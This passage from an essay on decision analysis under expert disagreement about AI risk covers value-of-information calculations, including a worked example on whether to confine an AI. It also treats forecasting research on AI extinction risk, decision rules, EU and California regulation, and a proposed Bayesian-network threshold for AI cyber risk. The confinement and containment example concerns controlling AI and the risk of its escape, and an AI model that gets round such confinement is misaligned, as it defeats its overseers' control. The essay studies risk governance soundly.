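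Research rarely reveals the true risk with certainty. Suppose the remedy costs 4 and a test identifies the correct risk 80% of the time. A "low" result would reduce the estimated average risk to 2.6%, so the company would not buy the remedy, and the test would be worth 0.7. If the test were right only 60% of the time, a "low" result would still leave the estimate at 4.2%. The company would buy the remedy whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing even though it changed the estimate.

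An analyst can use the same method to decide which of Bostrom's and Goertzel's disputes to investigate before choosing whether to confine an AI. The next table uses the authors' weights and the original invented effects. The last column shows how much the expected risk would fall because the analyst could make a better choice:

| Dispute settled | Risk without confinement if Bostrom is right | Risk without confinement if Goertzel is right | Value for the confinement decision |
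|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0007 |
| Human-given goals | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| AI's own goals | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0 |

The dispute about the AI's own goals affects the risk estimate more than the dispute about containment does, but settling it would not help with this decision. Settling it could be very valuable for another decision, such as whether to build the AI at all. Tornado charts and Sobol indices don't show this difference because they don't account for the available options.

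### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that links such events to the final outcome.

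The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was, and what they would think of the extinction risk if it did or did not happen. If *U* is extinction and *c* is the event, a question's score is

score = [P(c) × KL(c) + P(not c) × KL(not c)] / H(U)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far an answer would move the forecaster's belief. If the answer moves a probability from *p* to *q*, the divergence is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). H(U), the entropy of *U*, measures how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with. The score would be 0% for an irrelevant answer and 100% for one that settled whether extinction would happen.

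The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's access to money, voting, movement or other basic freedoms. None of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored above 0.3%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the forecasting sites.

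These results are preliminary because only eight people rated most questions, and they had to make difficult conditional forecasts about small probabilities, sometimes in a minute or less. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that experts and superforecasters need different information to change their minds. Both groups valued questions about concrete harms, but the experts put more value on questions about alignment.

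The researchers' "value of information" score measures a change in belief, not the information's value for a decision. Learning whether the risk is 1% or 9% would score about 9.7%, higher than any question in the study. The score would be the same whether the remedy cost 4 or 10, although the information is worth 1.5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The questions are a good place to look for useful research, but someone still has to work out what each answer would lead people to do.

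The score also doesn't measure what an event would cause. The experts thought extinction much more likely if AI took away many people's basic freedoms by 2030. One reader objected that such a warning could prompt people to act and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that experts might doubt this particular warning would prompt a useful response. In another of its studies, participants worried about AI said that escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly because such incidents could prompt people to act. A government reacting to a warning should therefore consider both what the event reveals about AI and how people are likely to respond.

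### Acting on a range of probabilities

Sometimes nobody can settle the disagreement before the decision. Suppose the company with a risk of 1% or 9% can also buy a partial remedy, which costs 1 and halves the risk:

| Option | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | Expected loss if the risk is 9% | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Partial remedy | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
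| Full remedy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A company that minimises *expected loss* would buy the partial remedy. Calculating expected loss requires weights, which the experts may also disagree about, but the company can check whether that disagreement changes its choice. Here the partial remedy is best for any weight on the 9% figure between 0.125 and 0.625, so two people who set that weight at 0.2 and 0.6 would make the same choice.

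A company that *guards against the worst case* would buy the full remedy, because that remedy's largest expected loss is 4. The company needs no weights, but its choice depends heavily on the top of the range, which a single worried expert may have supplied. The partial remedy would be best if the top were 5%, and the full remedy if it were 7%. The company would also ignore how unlikely the worst case was, so it would pay 5.4 for the full remedy to avoid a possible expected loss of 5.5, even if the 9% figure had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

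A government that guards against the worst case may reject the option that looks most cautious, because a precaution can create risks of its own. In the confinement example, the highest risks come from Bostrom's figures, so the government would choose confinement however little weight it gave him. If confinement had raised the risk on Bostrom's figures, the government would have rejected it.

The company could instead choose an option that *performs acceptably across the range*. If it can tolerate an expected loss of up to 6, doing nothing fails and both remedies pass. The difficulty is setting the limit, since every option passes at 10 and none passes at 3. The company would also need another way to choose among the acceptable options.

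Expected loss seems the best default when the weights have some support or when the same option has the lowest expected loss across a wide range of weights. Guarding against the worst case is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible and protection requires little sacrifice. A limit on acceptable performance is most useful for rejecting bad options before comparing the others. Where all three rules lead to the same option, the decision-maker doesn't need to choose between the rules.

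### Ranking measures without agreeing on the risk

Suppose two models estimate a company's expected annual loss from cyberattacks at $10 million and $100 million. Safeguard A would prevent 50% of the loss and costs $8 million a year, while safeguard B would prevent 30% and costs $6 million. A ranks first under both models, in total loss prevented and in loss prevented per dollar spent, because each safeguard's benefit is proportional to the annual loss.

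The company can use that ranking to choose a safeguard if it has already decided to buy exactly one, but whether to buy any also depends on the size of the annual loss. If the loss is $10 million, A would save $5 million and B $3 million, so neither is worth its price. If the loss is $100 million, A would save $50 million, and B would still be worth buying after A because it would prevent $15 million of the remaining $50 million.

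Rankings are also less stable when measures address different risks. If measure A halves losses from ransomware and measure B halves losses from espionage, tripling the estimated losses from espionage may reverse their ranking.

Experts can also agree on which measures are useful without agreeing on a risk figure. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies might take. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62% to 87% for pre-release outside audits.

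These results give a regulator a reason to consider such measures before anyone settles the size of the risks. But the percentages show how many experts thought a measure would work, not how much they expected it to reduce the risk. If 90% of experts expect a small benefit from one measure and 60% expect a large benefit from another, the second may be the better choice. The regulator would also have to compare the costs.

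### When the level matters

A law or company policy that sets a maximum risk depends on the risk figure itself, so it should specify how confident a company must be that the risk is below the limit. If the limit is 6% and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average of 5% is within the limit, but there is a 50% chance that the true risk is above it.

The decision can also depend on how the analyst combines the experts' estimates. Under a limit of 0.30, a project would fail if the analyst averaged Bostrom's and Goertzel's total probabilities (0.31) but pass if they averaged the odds (0.25). A developer that could choose the method after seeing the estimates would have an incentive to choose the one that let it proceed, so a regulator should fix the method in advance.

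Neither the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who follow the Code must assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They may express the results in words or numbers, and they set their own criteria for accepting a risk. They must apply those criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

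The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. The question of how to combine judgments may soon arise in practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants in a taskforce of the Code's signatories considered combining different companies' forecasts of AI capabilities into an industry-wide view.

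California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. According to CalMatters, large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers must be more open about how they define and assess their risk thresholds. The law defines catastrophic harm by its size, for instance more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two companies could both comply while accepting quite different probabilities of such a harm.

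Company thresholds mostly describe what an AI system can do. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise these thresholds for using yes-or-no limits and vague words such as "meaningful". They found a few measurable thresholds. The AI company Magic, for example, set one at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but OpenAI later removed that figure.

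The proposal would replace yes-or-no limits with a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of crossing a threshold. Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They use phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information, to show how analysts could build part of the network:

1. Break the threshold into variables, such as how realistic AI-written messages are, how well they target individuals, how far attackers can automate the work, and how many messages they send.
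2. Give each variable a small number of possible states and draw links between those that influence one another.
3. Set the probabilities using experiments, security data and expert judgment. In one experiment that the proposal cites, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for traditional phishing.
4. Calculate the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and update it when new evidence arrives.

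The weight given to an expert's estimate could still determine the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as if it came from a set of hypothetical cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 50%, and attackers then succeed in two of ten real trials. If her estimate counts as ten cases, the combined rate is (5 + 2) / 20 = 35%. If it counts as 90, the rate is (45 + 2) / 100 = 47%. With a threshold of 40%, these two weights would lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. An overconfident expert would therefore have more influence than she deserved.

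Graded responses would reduce this problem. Jackson and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to set intermediate limits as well as a final one. If a company added monitoring at 30%, restricted access at 40% and stopped deployment at 60%, a small error would usually change the safeguards by one step instead of determining whether the company released the system.

The network still can't determine what probability is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics. They add that companies and governments control AI cyber risks that other people are exposed to involuntarily, and that public pressure may take a long time to change safety standards.
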